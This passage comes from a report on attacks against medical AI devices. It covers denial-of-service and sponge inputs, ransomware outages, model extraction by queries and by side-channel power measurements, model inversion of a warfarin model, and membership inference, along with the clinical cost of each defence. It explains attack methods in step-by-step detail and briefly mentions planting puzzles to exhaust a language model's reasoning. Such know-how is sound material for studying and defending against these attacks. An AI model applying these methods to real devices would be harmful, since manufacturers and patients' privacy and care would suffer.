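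### Flooding and battery drain

The most familiar denial-of-service attack is flooding, in which the attacker sends more requests than a server can handle. An attacker using ordinary 4-second scans would have to raise the traffic from 10 scans every 100 seconds to 24 to reach the same 96% load. The mean wait would be only 48 seconds, because in the formula many short jobs cause a shorter wait than a few very long ones at the same load.

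An administrator could notice the extra traffic and limit how many scans each user may send. As Shumailov and colleagues point out, such limits don't stop sponge examples, which increase the computation each request needs without adding requests. A limit on each user's total computing time would work against both kinds of attack.

Attackers can also drain a battery without involving the model, for instance by repeatedly contacting a wearable to keep its radio from entering sleep mode. The device could ignore unknown senders, but checking each sender's identity also uses energy. Chase and colleagues note that limited power, memory and computing capacity can restrict a manufacturer's choice of security measures.

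### The Elekta attack

Ransomware encrypts files or locks computers until the victim pays. When it hits a cloud supplier, it can affect many hospitals at once, including those with well-protected networks. The 2021 attack on Elekta affected over 170 facilities, according to Chase and colleagues.

Becker's Hospital Review's *Cyberattack prompts canceled cancer treatment appointments at 2 health systems* also gives a figure of about 170, but for American customers whose service the attack interrupted. An Elekta spokesman gave a lower count of about 42 sites with disrupted service, according to Healthcare Facilities Today's *Cyber Attack Disrupts Cancer Treatments* (2021). The larger figure may include customers that lost little, such as Lifespan, which rescheduled its patients as a precaution although early reports from Elekta indicated that the attack hadn't reached the part of the cloud that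 hosted Lifespan's software.

Part of the outage came from the response to the attack. The HIPAA Journal's *Radiation Treatments Disrupted After Cyberattack on Software Vendor* reports that Elekta took its older cloud storage system offline on 20 April to contain the threat. That may well have been the right decision, but a precautionary shutdown affects a clinic waiting for a treatment plan in the same way an attack does.

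About 50 patients at Southcoast Health had their treatment interrupted, and Emory Healthcare moved some patients to its other hospitals. Lifespan rescheduled its cancelled appointments for 10 and 11 April, a few days after the interruption. It is not known whether these delays made anyone's cancer worse, but radiotherapy usually consists of many small doses over several weeks, and a long gap between doses gives tumour cells time to regrow.

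### Measured effects of hospital outages

The best evidence on deaths comes from *Hacked to Pieces?* (Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay, 2026), which linked ransomware attacks on American hospitals to Medicare insurance claims. The earlier manuscript of the same name (McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay) describes 74 attacks on 163 hospitals between 2016 and 2021. The researchers compared each attacked hospital with others in the same state but outside its local area, because patients might have gone to nearby hospitals instead.

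Marginal Revolution's *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients* (2026) reprints the published findings. The number of patients treated fell by 17% to 24% in the first week and recovered within three weeks. Among patients already in hospital when the attack began, deaths in hospital rose by 34% to 38% in relative terms. *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks*, a review by Straw, Kumar and colleagues (2026), reports that the study estimated 69 to 76 additional deaths among Medicare patients over the six years.

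The evidence on neighbouring hospitals is less consistent. McGlave and colleagues found no increase in deaths at these hospitals. Straw and colleagues cite a study of a single attack in which survival with good brain function after a cardiac arrest outside hospital fell from 40% to 4.5%. The findings could both be right, because cardiac arrests are a small share of admissions and short delays matter much more for them. The percentages may also rest on few patients, since they come from one attack.

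Straw and colleagues collected 316 reports of harm from 59 studies and from Reddit posts. They identified two groups at particular risk: people who need treatment within minutes or hours, such as those with a stroke or major injuries, and people who depend on digital systems and can deteriorate quickly without them, such as patients with cancer or diabetes. In some hospitals that lost their cloud-based chemotherapy software, clinicians had to reconstruct doses from memory.

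These studies help show which patients can't wait and how quickly a hospital's alternatives can run out, but none of them measures the effect of losing an AI model alone. A ransomware attack can cut off patient records, laboratory results, scans and telephones at once, whereas losing one image-reading tool would normally do far less harm.

### Why a silent delay can be worse than a visible stop

A delay injures a patient when noticing the problem and using the fallback together take longer than the time available for treatment. Suppose a brain scan must be read within 20 minutes, and a radiologist can read it within 10 minutes of a request. If the AI software fails with a clear error message, staff can call the radiologist immediately and meet the deadline. If it falls behind without a warning and nobody notices for 15 minutes, the reading arrives after 25 minutes, even though the fallback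 worked as planned.

Silent delays are easy to miss because a missing result can look like a reassuring one. When software marks urgent scans in a list, a scan it hasn't processed looks the same as one it has found to be normal. A glucose app that keeps showing the last reading can look healthy while the patient's blood sugar falls. According to an unverified Reddit post that Straw and colleagues quote, staff made a similar mistake during a cyberattack when they took the mother's heart rate on a monitor for her baby's, and the baby died.

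An outage that staff notice is still dangerous if they have no adequate fallback. *Media Framing and Portrayals of Ransomware Impacts on Informatics, Employees, and Patients* describes a 2019 attack on an Alabama hospital that left staff unable to monitor fetal heartbeats for eight days. Staff knew the computers were down, but a lawsuit alleged that the loss of monitoring led to an infant's death, because the doctor would otherwise have seen the need for a caesarean section.

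Distance also affects the fallback. *What happens to rural hospitals during a ransomware attack?* found that admissions in the first week fell by similar amounts at rural (14.7%) and urban (16.9%) hospitals. But according to a study that Straw and colleagues cite, the nearest unaffected hospital was four to seven times as far from the rural hospitals as from the urban ones, in distance and travel time.

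### Time limits and input caps

Shumailov and colleagues suggest measuring how much time or energy ordinary inputs take, then stopping any calculation that uses much more. In the queue example, a 10-second limit would reduce the mean wait from 8 minutes to about 2.3 seconds, even with a tenth of the scans still under attack.

A time limit protects the other patients but leaves the attacked scan without a result. The software should send that scan to a person, with a clear message. Otherwise, the attacker could use the time limit to make one patient's scan disappear from the process. A tight limit might also reject genuine but complicated cases, such as a scan with many tumours.

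Manufacturers can cap the size of the input, the length of the output and the number of boxes a detector may compare. But an attacker might fill the capped list of boxes with false ones and crowd out a real lesion. A detector that reaches its cap should therefore report that its result is incomplete.

A cap on reasoning doesn't have to make a model less accurate. In one test in *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025), accuracy rose from 82.2% to 87.3% as average reasoning length grew from 385 to 1,100 tokens, but the gains eventually stopped. To find where the benefit ends, *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) cuts off a model's reasoning after each step and has it answer from that point. The earliest cut with the highest accuracy shows how much reasoning was useful. A manufacturer could run the same test on its own medical task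 before locking the model.

Another method, *THOUGHTTERMINATOR* (2025), periodically interrupts the model to tell it how many tokens it has left. Neither these reminders nor a fixed cap fully protects against Kumar and colleagues' attack, because a model that works on the planted puzzle first can use up its tokens before it reaches the doctor's question. Filtering out the puzzle isn't reliable either, because an attacker can mix it into facts that the model needs for its answer.

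### Watchdogs and fallbacks

A watchdog timer is a circuit or program that restarts a device unless the main software regularly signals that it is running. It catches a frozen computer but not a slow one, since software with an 8-minute backlog can still send the signal on time. The device also needs to check the age of each result and raise an alarm when one is overdue. It should set aside any scan that caused a restart, or it may keep reloading it and freezing.

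A model that runs on the hospital's own computer or the patient's device keeps working when the cloud fails. Locked models are well suited to this because they don't need new training data to keep giving the same answers. However, ransomware can still infect a local computer, and storing the model there gives the computer's owner white-box access. If a manufacturer relies on a cloud supplier, Chase and colleagues recommend using the purchasing controls in ISO 13485, the quality-management standard for medical devices, to require a contingency plan.

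The last fallback is a manual procedure, such as reading scans without the software or calculating a dose from a printed chart. It works only if staff can reach current information during an outage and there are enough trained people to do the extra work. It can also remove safety checks. ASTRO's *Cyberattacks on Radiation Oncology Facilities* reports that after a 2019 cyberattack on a Canadian radiotherapy department, patients went several days without treatment and were then treated for several more days without the information system that normally verifies treatment. Clinicians there had to weigh the risk of a longer gap against the risk of an unchecked dose. It is easier to make that decision carefully before an attack than during one.

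## Model extraction: copying the model

A manufacturer may spend years collecting scans and paying doctors to label them before it can train a model. Someone who copies the finished model gets much of the benefit of that work for far less money. The copying itself doesn't hurt patients, but later use of the copy may.

The quickest way to copy a model is to steal its file. If an app stores the model unencrypted on a patient's phone, anyone who can read the file gets a perfect copy without querying the model. *Informationally Compressive Anonymization* (2026), a paper on protecting sensitive data in machine learning, calls this direct model theft, as distinct from extraction, in which the attacker never sees the file.

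To extract a model by queries, the attacker sends it inputs xᵢ, records the answers, and trains a surrogate g, with its own parameters φ, to give the same answers:

min over φ of the average of L(g(xᵢ; φ), f(xᵢ; θ))

An attacker trains the surrogate model in the ordinary way, except that the labels come from the manufacturer's model instead of from doctors. The surrogate can behave similarly to the original even if it has a different structure and shares none of its parameters.

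Joud, Moëllic and colleagues (2021), in *A Review of Confidentiality Threats Against Embedded Neural Network Models*, distinguish between a copy's accuracy and its fidelity. Accuracy is how often the copy is right, and fidelity is how often it agrees with the original, including when the original is wrong. A competitor who wants a cheap product cares about accuracy, while someone preparing an evasion attack needs fidelity, because the aim is to find inputs that the original gets wrong.

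### Solving a small model exactly

Some models are so simple that the attacker can calculate their parameters. A logistic model with 30 features, such as age and blood-test results, gives the probability

p = 1/(1 + e^−(w₁x₁ + … + w₃₀x₃₀ + b))

It has 31 unknowns, the 30 weights and b. Rearranging the formula gives

ln(p/(1 − p)) = w₁x₁ + … + w₃₀x₃₀ + b

If the device returns exact probabilities, each query gives one linear equation, so 31 suitable queries are enough. The attacker could first set every feature to zero. If the answer is 0.2, then b = ln(0.2/0.8) ≈ −1.39. Next, the attacker changes only the first feature, to 1. If the answer is now 0.5, then w₁ + b = ln(0.5/0.5) = 0, so w₁ ≈ 1.39. Another 29 queries give the other weights. If the device rejects such unrealistic inputs, 31 realistic ones will also work, as long as none of the equations follows from the others.

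In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016), Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues copied six logistic models by querying them. Each copy took 41 queries on average and agreed with the original on every input tested. Copying a diabetes model with eight features took nine queries. For a small neural network with 2,225 parameters, it took 11,125 queries to reach 99.96% agreement with the original. When the models returned only labels, attacks could take up to 100 times as many queries.

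Extraction can be easier when a device explains its answers, according to *SoK* (2026), a survey of privacy attacks that use explanations. Suppose the logistic model also reports how fast p changes with each feature. That rate is p(1 − p)wᵢ, so with a single query the attacker can divide by p(1 − p) to get all 30 weights and then calculate b. The heat maps that imaging software draws over a scan are much less precise, but they show which parts of the image affected the answer.

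### Copying deep networks

Image classifiers have millions of parameters, so their equations are much harder to solve. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues, 2026) reports that methods for recovering exact parameters from a model's answers rely on high-precision arithmetic and work only on fairly small or simple networks. Attackers therefore usually settle for a surrogate, a model that behaves similarly. Its quality depends on how many queries they can send, how closely their images resemble the original training data, and whether the answers include probabilities.

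In *Assessing Risk of Stealing Proprietary Models for Medical Imaging Tasks*, Raj, Swaika and colleagues (2025) limited the attacker to 5,000 queries, each returning only the top label. One target was RadFormer, a model that detects gallbladder cancer in ultrasound images. The attacker had none of RadFormer's training images but had 15,800 frames from public ultrasound videos. The attacker trained a first copy on RadFormer's labels for 5,000 frames, used that copy to predict labels for the rest, and trained the final copy on both sets.

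| Model | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity | Agreement with RadFormer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RadFormer | 90.16% | 92.86% | 90% | – |
| Most accurate copy | 77.05% | 90% | 76% | 77.05% |
| Copy with highest fidelity | 72.95% | 81% | 79% | 80.33% |

Sensitivity is the share of cancers the model detects, and specificity is the share of patients without cancer whom it correctly clears. The percentages are consistent with a test set of 122 images, which would mean the two copies' accuracies differ by only five images. Raj and colleagues emphasise that the best copy was more accurate than two radiologists, who scored 70% and 68.3%. However, it raised more false alarms than either radiologist, as their specificities were 87.3% and 81.1%.

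A copy can be much worse if the attacker queries the model with unsuitable images. Wang and Luan (2026), in *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, copied a classifier of colon-tissue images by querying it with everyday photographs and images of kidney cells. The original was 85.72% accurate. The paper's table lists accuracies of 34.69% for a copy trained on probabilities and 36.32% for one trained on labels, but its text lists 37.06% and 40.15%. Guessing among the nine tissue types would be about 11% accurate. The researchers had poisoned the original earlier in the experiment, so these results are a poor guide to how well someone could copy an unpoisoned model.

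The copy's accuracy also depends on the attacker's method. For classifiers of everyday photographs, Wang and Luan list copies with accuracies from 29.58% to 94.86%. The most accurate copy came from a model that scored 95.54%.

An attacker without medical images can also alter other pictures to use in their place. Shen, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) did this to copy CheXagent, a model that writes chest X-ray reports, in *Medical Multimodal Model Stealing Attacks via Adversarial Domain Alignment*. They started with 500 small everyday photographs. CheXagent's reports on the unaltered photographs were short and repetitive, and rarely mentioned disease. To get more varied reports, they had another language model write a wider range of findings, then used the fast gradient sign method to alter each photograph so that their surrogate model would produce those findings. They sent the altered photographs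 to CheXagent, which reported an enlarged heart and low lung volumes for a photograph of a mushroom. They then trained the surrogate on CheXagent's reports and repeated the process, using 1,500 queries in total.

The researchers scored the reports by how well their medical findings matched radiologists' findings. A copy built from a general-purpose model reached about 75% of CheXagent's score on two collections of X-rays. Another copy reached 90% and 99%, but it started from a version of CheXagent that lacked medical training only in its language part, an advantage a real attacker might not have. CheXagent itself scored only 20.7 and 26.1 out of 100, so even a close copy matched the radiologists' findings poorly.

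### Reading parameters from the hardware

A chip's power use and electromagnetic signals vary slightly with the numbers it processes. Someone who has the device can measure these variations, and devices are often easy to get because hospitals resell old equipment and patients keep monitors at home. All devices with the same version of a locked model have the same parameters, so an attacker needs only one.

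The attacker first works out the network's structure. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026), a survey, describes how different types of layer leave recognisable patterns in a power recording and how timing gives clues to the size of each layer.

The attacker can then look for the parameters by correlation analysis. A network multiplies each input by a weight and adds the result to a running total:

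zᵢ₊₁ = wᵢxᵢ + zᵢ

The attacker knows the input and the total so far, guesses the weight, and predicts how many 1s the new total will contain in binary. Suppose the total starts at zero, the weight is either 3 or 5, and the attacker tries the inputs 1, 2 and 3. A weight of 3 gives totals of 3, 6 and 9, which all contain two 1s. A weight of 5 gives 5, 10 and 15, which contain two, two and four. If the signal is stronger for the third input, the weight is probably 5. Real measurements are noisy, so the attacker has to compare the predictions with a very large number of recordings.

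*BarraCUDA* (Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2023) used this method on two Nvidia Jetson boards, small computers for running neural networks outside data centres. Collecting the recordings took ten days on one board and one day on the other. Aligning them took another day or two, and the attack then needed five or six minutes per weight. At five minutes each, extracting the 11 million weights of the image classifier ResNet-18 would take about 105 years on one computer, although an attacker could divide the work among many. Nvidia acknowledged the findings and recommended preventing physical access, which a manufacturer can't do once a device is in a patient's home.

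In *Kraken*, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) extended the attack to the specialised circuits that newer graphics processors use for neural networks, though only on a network with two layers. They also detected a graphics card's signals from 100 cm away, through glass, while it ran a language model. That experiment was exploratory and did not come close to copying the whole model. But they point out that when a developer adapts a public model by changing a small set of weights, the attacker needs to recover only that set. This could apply to medical products built on public models.

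Copying an entire deep network is much harder than these demonstrations suggest. In simulations with no measurement noise, Qaiss and colleagues needed 5,000 recordings to make a working copy of an eight-layer network and 20,000 for an 11-layer one, but 200,000 weren't enough for ResNet-18, which has 21 layers. Recovering exact weights took more than 150,000 recordings even for a simple network. One reason is that when the running total is large, rounding can make two slightly different weights produce the same stored number, so measuring it can't distinguish them. Deeper layers also receive less varied inputs, which gives the attacker less to compare.

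The researchers then added noise at a level estimated from the BarraCUDA measurements. With 12.24 million recordings of a trained network, they recovered only 33.9% of the weights in the first layer and 1.74% in the second. The earlier experiment did better partly because it used random weights and gave the attack the correct earlier values at each step.

Small devices may be easier targets. Qaiss and colleagues tested only floating-point networks, and suggest that whole-number networks, which many portable devices use, might present fewer obstacles. Microcontrollers also calculate one step at a time, which makes their signals easier to interpret. *Leaky Nets* (2021) describes how to recover models and their inputs from microcontrollers with simple power and timing measurements. In *When Side-Channel Attacks Break the Black-Box Property of Embedded Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the attacker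 targets the scores that a microcontroller computes but doesn't display, so a device's owner may be able to recover probabilities that the screen doesn't show.

### How a copy could harm patients

The manufacturer bears the direct loss, because competitors can undercut it and customers can stop paying for queries. Patients are at risk if an attacker uses the copy to prepare an evasion attack.

There is some evidence that a better copy helps an attacker make altered images that fool the original. When Qaiss and colleagues kept the layers they had recovered and retrained the rest, images altered to fool this copy also fooled the original more often than images made with a surrogate trained from scratch. However, they tested only everyday photographs. Shen and colleagues suggest that an attacker could use a copied report-writing model to make the original fabricate medical information, but they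 didn't test this, and Raj and colleagues also stopped once they had a copy. An attacker may not need to copy the model, since Ghosh and colleagues used only public surrogates and their attacks still had some effect on commercial models.

A copy can also help an attacker recover patient data, which the next section covers. Wang and Luan appear to have tried this with their 36.32% copy. A model trained on the reconstructed images reached an accuracy of only 20.18%, so errors in the copy may have carried over into the reconstruction.

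Someone could also sell the copy as a diagnostic product without testing it. Suppose a clinic used the most accurate copy of RadFormer on 1,000 patients, of whom 100 had gallbladder cancer. The copy would miss about 10 cancers, compared with 7 for the original, and raise 216 false alarms instead of 90. Each false alarm could lead to more scans or unnecessary surgery. If RadFormer's developers later corrected an error in the original, the copy would still have it.

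### Defences and their clinical cost

Rate limits are easy to add but mostly just delay extraction. The 5,000 queries in Raj and colleagues' attack equal about 14 hours of ordinary traffic at the previous section's imagined hospital server, which receives a scan every 10 seconds. A limit of 100 scans per account per day would only stretch the attack to 50 days. No practical limit would stop a 31-query attack, and a strict limit could leave a busy clinic without results.

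Monitoring can detect unusual queries. Software that accepted only chest X-rays would probably have rejected Shen and colleagues' photographs, and would also catch ordinary mistakes, such as a scan of the wrong body part. This kind of check would be less useful against Raj and colleagues' attack, which used real ultrasound images. A patient with unusual anatomy could trigger an alarm, so the software should alert an administrator without withholding the result. A device that an attacker uses offline at home can't send these alerts.

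A manufacturer can also make the model's answers less informative. Wang and Luan compile results for seven attacks on a classifier of everyday photographs. The table gives the accuracy of the copies, first for the simplest attack and then for the most effective attack against each defence.

| Defence | Simplest attack | Most successful attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.32% | 87.86% |
| Rounded probabilities | 86.91% | 87.37% |
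| Labels only | 83.51% | 86.16% |
| ModelGuard-W (alters probabilities) | 75.06% | 85.63% |
| QUEEN (alters probabilities) | 10% | 84.24% |

The QUEEN defence made copies from the simplest attack no more accurate than random guessing among ten classes, but a better attack recovered almost all of the lost accuracy. Withholding the model's probabilities lowered the accuracy of the best attacker's copy by less than two percentage points.

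Hiding confidence scores to make a model harder to copy could also deprive doctors of information they need. If a device reports only "cancer", a radiologist can't tell a score of 0.55, which might call for another scan, from one of 0.97, which might justify a biopsy. Triage software also needs scores to put the most urgent cases first. A reasonable compromise is to show the score on the radiologist's screen but leave it out of any interface that returns results in bulk.

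Defending a model by altering its answers can be worse than withholding them. Raj and colleagues tested three defences that alter answers and found that none worked consistently. When a copy became less accurate, the original usually did too. Shen and colleagues argue that adding noise is unsuitable for medical reports because they have to be accurate.

A watermark helps a manufacturer prove theft but doesn't prevent it. In one version, the manufacturer trains the model to give particular answers to a secret set of inputs, then checks whether a suspected copy gives the same answers. The secret inputs must look nothing like a patient's scan, so that a real scan doesn't trigger this hidden rule. Wang and Luan also describe a defence that alters the original model's answers so that any copy learns a backdoor. This would be reckless in medicine, because if someone sold the copy, the patients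 it was used on would bear the risk.

Encryption protects a stored model file with little effect on clinicians, as long as the attacker can't get the key. Keeping the key in a secure chip makes it harder to get. But the device has to decrypt the parameters to use them, so encryption doesn't stop someone from measuring the calculation. To make those measurements less useful, a manufacturer can make each step take the same time or add random delays, but both use extra time and battery power that a small wearable may not have to spare.

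## Model inversion and membership inference: recovering patient data from the model

A locked model's parameters can keep traces of the patient records it was trained on. Model inversion can reveal a sensitive fact about a person, such as a gene variant, or reconstruct part of the training data. Membership inference reveals only whether a person's record was in that data. Prompt injection can also expose patient data, but mostly from documents that a language model can read during the attack.

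### Guessing a gene from a warfarin dose

Fredrikson, Lantz and colleagues (2014) first described model inversion in *Privacy in Pharmacogenetics*, a study of the drug warfarin, which prevents blood clots. Too little leaves a patient at risk of a stroke, too much can cause uncontrolled bleeding, and the right dose can differ tenfold between patients. Two genes, VKORC1 and CYP2C9, explain part of the difference. The researchers trained a linear model on data from 2,644 patients to predict the dose from these genes and from factors such as age, height, race and other medicines.

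The attacker in the study wants to know a patient's VKORC1 variant. They can run the model, and they know some facts about the patient, how common each gene variant and other characteristic is, and the patient's stable dose, which is the one the doctors eventually settled on. For each possible variant v, the attacker calculates

score(v) = Σ π(y, f(x′)) · Π pᵢ(x′ᵢ)

The sum covers every possible patient x′ who has variant v and matches the known facts. Each pᵢ(x′ᵢ) is the share of people with that characteristic, and π(y, f(x′)) is the probability that the true dose is y when the model predicts f(x′). The attacker can estimate π from the model's published error. The attacker then guesses the variant with the highest score.

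In an invented example, the attacker knows everything about a patient except the VKORC1 variant, which can be G/G, A/G or A/A. The patient takes 22 mg a week, and the model's errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 mg.

| Variant | Share of population | Predicted weekly dose | Relative fit to 22 mg | Probability after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G/G | 36% | 45 mg | 0.07 | 5% |
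| A/G | 34% | 33 mg | 0.55 | 36% |
| A/A | 30% | 21 mg | 1.00 | 59% |

The attacker would guess A/A, the least common variant, and would probably be right.

In the real data, the attack identified the VKORC1 variant correctly for up to 58% of patients, compared with 36% for always guessing the most common variant. A model trained specifically to predict the variant did only about 5 percentage points better than the attack. For CYP2C9, neither method beat always guessing the most common variant, which was right 75% of the time.

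### When a correct guess is not a leak

The attack inferred VKORC1 variants only about 3 percentage points more accurately for patients in the training data than for other patients. Most of its success came from a pattern in the general population, where people with certain variants need less warfarin.

Some privacy researchers argue that such inferences are not privacy breaches. *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation* (Bun, Desfontaines, Dwork and colleagues, 2021) makes this argument about the US census, using smoking as an example. Research has shown that smoking causes cancer, so anyone who knows that Mr S smokes can infer that he has a higher risk. Researchers would have reached the same conclusion about smoking without his data, so they did not violate his privacy. By this reasoning, only the extra 3 points in the warfarin study are a leak from the training data.

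A manufacturer can stop the model from memorising a patient's record by leaving it out of the training data, but the model will still learn patterns that apply to everyone. This distinction matters less to a patient whose gene variant an insurer has guessed, and who may never have contributed data or used the device. To make that guess, though, the insurer would need to know the patient's dose, which most outsiders would not.

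### Reconstructing images and text

*Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures* (Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart, 2015) extended inversion to models that output confidence scores. An attacker can start with a blank image and adjust its pixels to raise the model's confidence in a chosen answer. This resembles an evasion attack, but with no limit on the size of the change. According to the review *Recent advances in defending the privacy attacks of large language models* (Aroua, Kammoun and colleagues, 2026), the 2015 attack produced recognisable images of people in a face-recognition system's training data.

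A face-recognition system has a separate label for each person, whereas a chest X-ray classifier's labels are diseases that thousands of patients share. Model inversion of the X-ray classifier would therefore more likely produce a blurred, typical picture of pneumonia than any one patient's X-ray.

Models that generate text or images are a greater worry because they can output a training record directly. To look for memorised text, an attacker has a language model write many passages and picks out those that it rates as much more likely than a second model does. These may come from the training data, whereas a passage that both models rate as likely is probably a stock phrase. Aroua and colleagues note that language models memorise rare sequences much more often than common ones, and in medicine a rare sequence may describe a patient with a rare disease.

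### How membership inference works

Models are often slightly more confident about records from their training data than about new ones. An attacker who has a patient's record can submit it and check whether the model's confidence is unusually high. But some records are easy for any model, so high confidence alone is weak evidence that a record was in the training data. *Frequency-Calibrated Membership Inference Attacks on Medical Image Diffusion Models* (2025) describes the same difficulty with image generators.

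The usual solution is to train reference models on similar data, some with the record and some without it, and to check which group the target's confidence resembles. Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026), in *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI*, a study in *Nature*, used this idea to measure how exposed each record is:

AUROC = Φ((μ_in − μ_out) / √(σ_in² + σ_out²))

Here μ_in and σ_in are the mean and standard deviation of the score among models trained with the record, and μ_out and σ_out are those for models trained without it. The score is ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the model's confidence in the correct answer. Suppose the average score is 3 with the record and 2 without it, or confidences of about 95% and 88%. If both standard deviations are 0.5, the AUROC is 0.92, meaning that a model trained with the record would give a higher score than one trained without it 92% of the time.

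In membership inference, the attacker must already have the record, or a good part of it, and learns only whether it was in the training data. That may be harmless if the data came from the general population, but Knolle and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts how well patients will respond to cancer immunotherapy, where membership reveals that the person has cancer. In *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (2025), Tonekaboni, Stempfle and colleagues also argue that detecting membership doesn't by itself show a privacy risk, and that it would be far more concerning if the attacker needed much less information about the person.

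### Why the attacker's prior knowledge is decisive

Suppose a membership test catches 10% of members and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. If a share q of the candidates were members, the chance that a flagged person is one of them is

P(member | flagged) = 0.10q / (0.10q + 0.01(1 − q))

If 100 of 10,000 candidates are members, the test flags 10 members and 99 non-members, so a flagged person has about a 9% chance of being a member. If 5,000 are members, it flags 500 members and 50 non-members, and the chance is about 91%.

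An attacker who tests a whole city's population therefore learns little from a positive result. An attacker who already knows that a person attended the clinic that supplied the data, in the right year, could become nearly certain that the person's record was in the training data, but would have had a good idea of this beforehand. The test also still misses 90% of members.

Reducing false alarms helps the attacker a lot. If the test wrongly flagged only 0.1% of non-members, the 9% would rise to about 50%. Researchers therefore usually report how many members an attack identifies at a very low false-positive rate, as *Estimating Model-Level Membership Inference Vulnerability Without Reference Models* (2025) explains.

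### Measurements on models that classify

Knolle and colleagues audited seven clinical datasets of images, ECGs and health records. They trained 200 models per dataset, each on a random half of the patients. The attacks did little better than chance when averaged over all records, but they were almost always right for a small group of patients.

Larger models put more patients at risk. On a dataset of skin photographs, no patients had an attack AUROC of at least 0.95 with a small network, but about one in ten did with a large one, which was also much better at diagnosis. Patients from small groups were often more exposed. Among the most vulnerable 1% of emergency-department records, patients with Medicaid, the American public insurance for people on low incomes, appeared 126% more often than in the whole dataset. In a mammography dataset, images with findings suspicious for cancer appeared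 nearly 13 times as often, even though the models had only learned to estimate breast density.

A real attacker would rarely have so many well-matched reference models. In a more realistic test, the researchers attacked two public chest X-ray models using one ready-made reference model and reached AUROCs of 0.61 and 0.65. The members and non-members in that test came from different hospitals, so the attack may have partly detected differences between the hospitals.

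Askari and Golnari (2026), in *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, added small classifiers to public foundation models and tested them on chest X-rays.

| Foundation model and classifier | Diagnostic AUROC | Attack AUROC | Members caught at 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiomedCLIP, linear | 0.733 | 0.568 | 0.47% |
| RAD-DINO, linear | 0.772 | 0.694 | 2.88% |
| RAD-DINO, neural network | 0.766 | 0.907 | 12.43% |

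If 1% of candidates were members, a person flagged by the attack in the last row would have about a 56% chance of being a member. The linear classifier on the same foundation model leaked much less and was at least as good at diagnosis. Removing most of the information about sex, race and age from the foundation model's output did not reduce the leak. These attacks relied on about 200 reference models, so they show what a well-equipped attacker could do.

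### Measurements on models that generate

A model that continues health records might complete one correctly because it memorised that patient's record or because the next event is medically predictable. *Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models* (Stibbe, Placidi and colleagues, 2026) tried to distinguish the two in a model trained on the records of 228,508 patients.

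In the first test, the model received up to 400 tokens of a patient's history and predicted the next 100. It did only 0.6 to 0.7 percentage points better for patients in the training data than for others. The second test used patients with a diagnosis of depression and gave the model just enough of the start of each record to identify the patient uniquely. The version of the model that performed best on new data produced the diagnosis in 16.4% of its continuations for training patients and 16.8% for the others. It also produced the diagnosis in 11% of continuations for training patients who had never been diagnosed with depression, so an attacker could not have trusted the answer. But the prompts were short, and a longer history might have revealed more.

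For the third test, they trained a second model after adding a random label, A or B, to the end of each patient's record. Medical knowledge cannot help predict a random label, so any success must come from memorisation. The AUROC for recovering the labels was 0.549 for training patients and 0.500 for others, which indicates weak memorisation. When the researchers deliberately overtrained a model on only 1,000 patients, it recovered their labels almost perfectly.

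The size of the training set also seems to matter for language models. Aroua and colleagues compare two earlier studies, in which membership attacks reached an AUROC of about 0.9 on small models fine-tuned for a task but did about as well as guessing on large general-purpose models. Medical developers often fine-tune models on small collections of records, so their models are closer to the first case.

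*A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference Attacks* (Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer, 2026) concludes that these attacks are a weak threat under realistic conditions and that developers who overestimate them sacrifice too much accuracy. That seems right for a typical patient in a large, general dataset. It is less reassuring for a model that one clinic trained on a few hundred people with the same stigmatised disease, because such a model is more likely to memorise its patients, and merely knowing that someone was in the training data would reveal their diagnosis.

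### Who is harmed, and for how long

None of these attacks changes a device's output, so the direct harm is to privacy. An employer or relative might learn of a diagnosis the patient had kept secret. The people in the training data may never have used the device, may live in another country, and often don't know their records were used.

Deleting a patient's original records doesn't prevent these attacks, because the locked model's parameters stay the same. The manufacturer has to train new parameters without the patient's data and install them on every device. Anyone who has copied the old model can still attack it.

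Memorisation may also harm patients without any attacker. In *Memorisation bias in medical AI*, Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026) compared models trained with and without a patient's earlier records, testing both on the same patient's later ones. When patients returned with a new condition, models trained on their old records were more likely to miss it. The average change in predicted probability was small, but some predictions moved by more than 70 percentage points, and in one ECG dataset the researchers detected effects more than 25 years later.

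The simulations did not include a clinician, and the number of additional missed diagnoses was modest even though the researchers had selected for patients with new conditions. The models trained on the old records were more accurate for patients whose health had not changed, so the problem could go undetected in a trial that mixed the two groups.

### Differential privacy and its clinical cost

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can affect a model. A training method K satisfies it if, for any two datasets D₁ and D₂ that differ in one person's record, and any set S of possible models,

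Pr[K(D₁) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[K(D₂) ∈ S]

A developer can make a model differentially private by adding random noise during training. A smaller value of the privacy parameter ε means more noise and stronger privacy. In membership inference, the share of members an attacker correctly identifies can be at most e^ε times the share of non-members wrongly flagged (the false-positive rate). With ε = 1 and a false-positive rate of 1%, no attack can identify more than 2.7% of members. With ε = 5, e^ε is about 148, so the guarantee barely limits attacks at that false-positive rate.

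The guarantee doesn't cover general facts about a population, so it doesn't necessarily stop the warfarin attack. But at ε = 1, the noise disrupted the relationship between genes and dose so much that the attack on VKORC1 was only about 5 percentage points better than guessing, and no better for training patients than for others. At ε = 20, the attack worked almost as well as it did without protection.

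Fredrikson and colleagues then simulated a clinical trial to see how the noise would affect patients. They drew patients from the 853 they had kept out of the training data and followed each for 90 simulated days. One group started on a standard dose of 10 mg a day, another on a dose from the ordinary genetic model, and a third on a dose from a model with differential privacy. In every group, simulated blood tests guided later changes to the dose. They used the predicted clotting levels to estimate the risks of stroke, bleeding and death.

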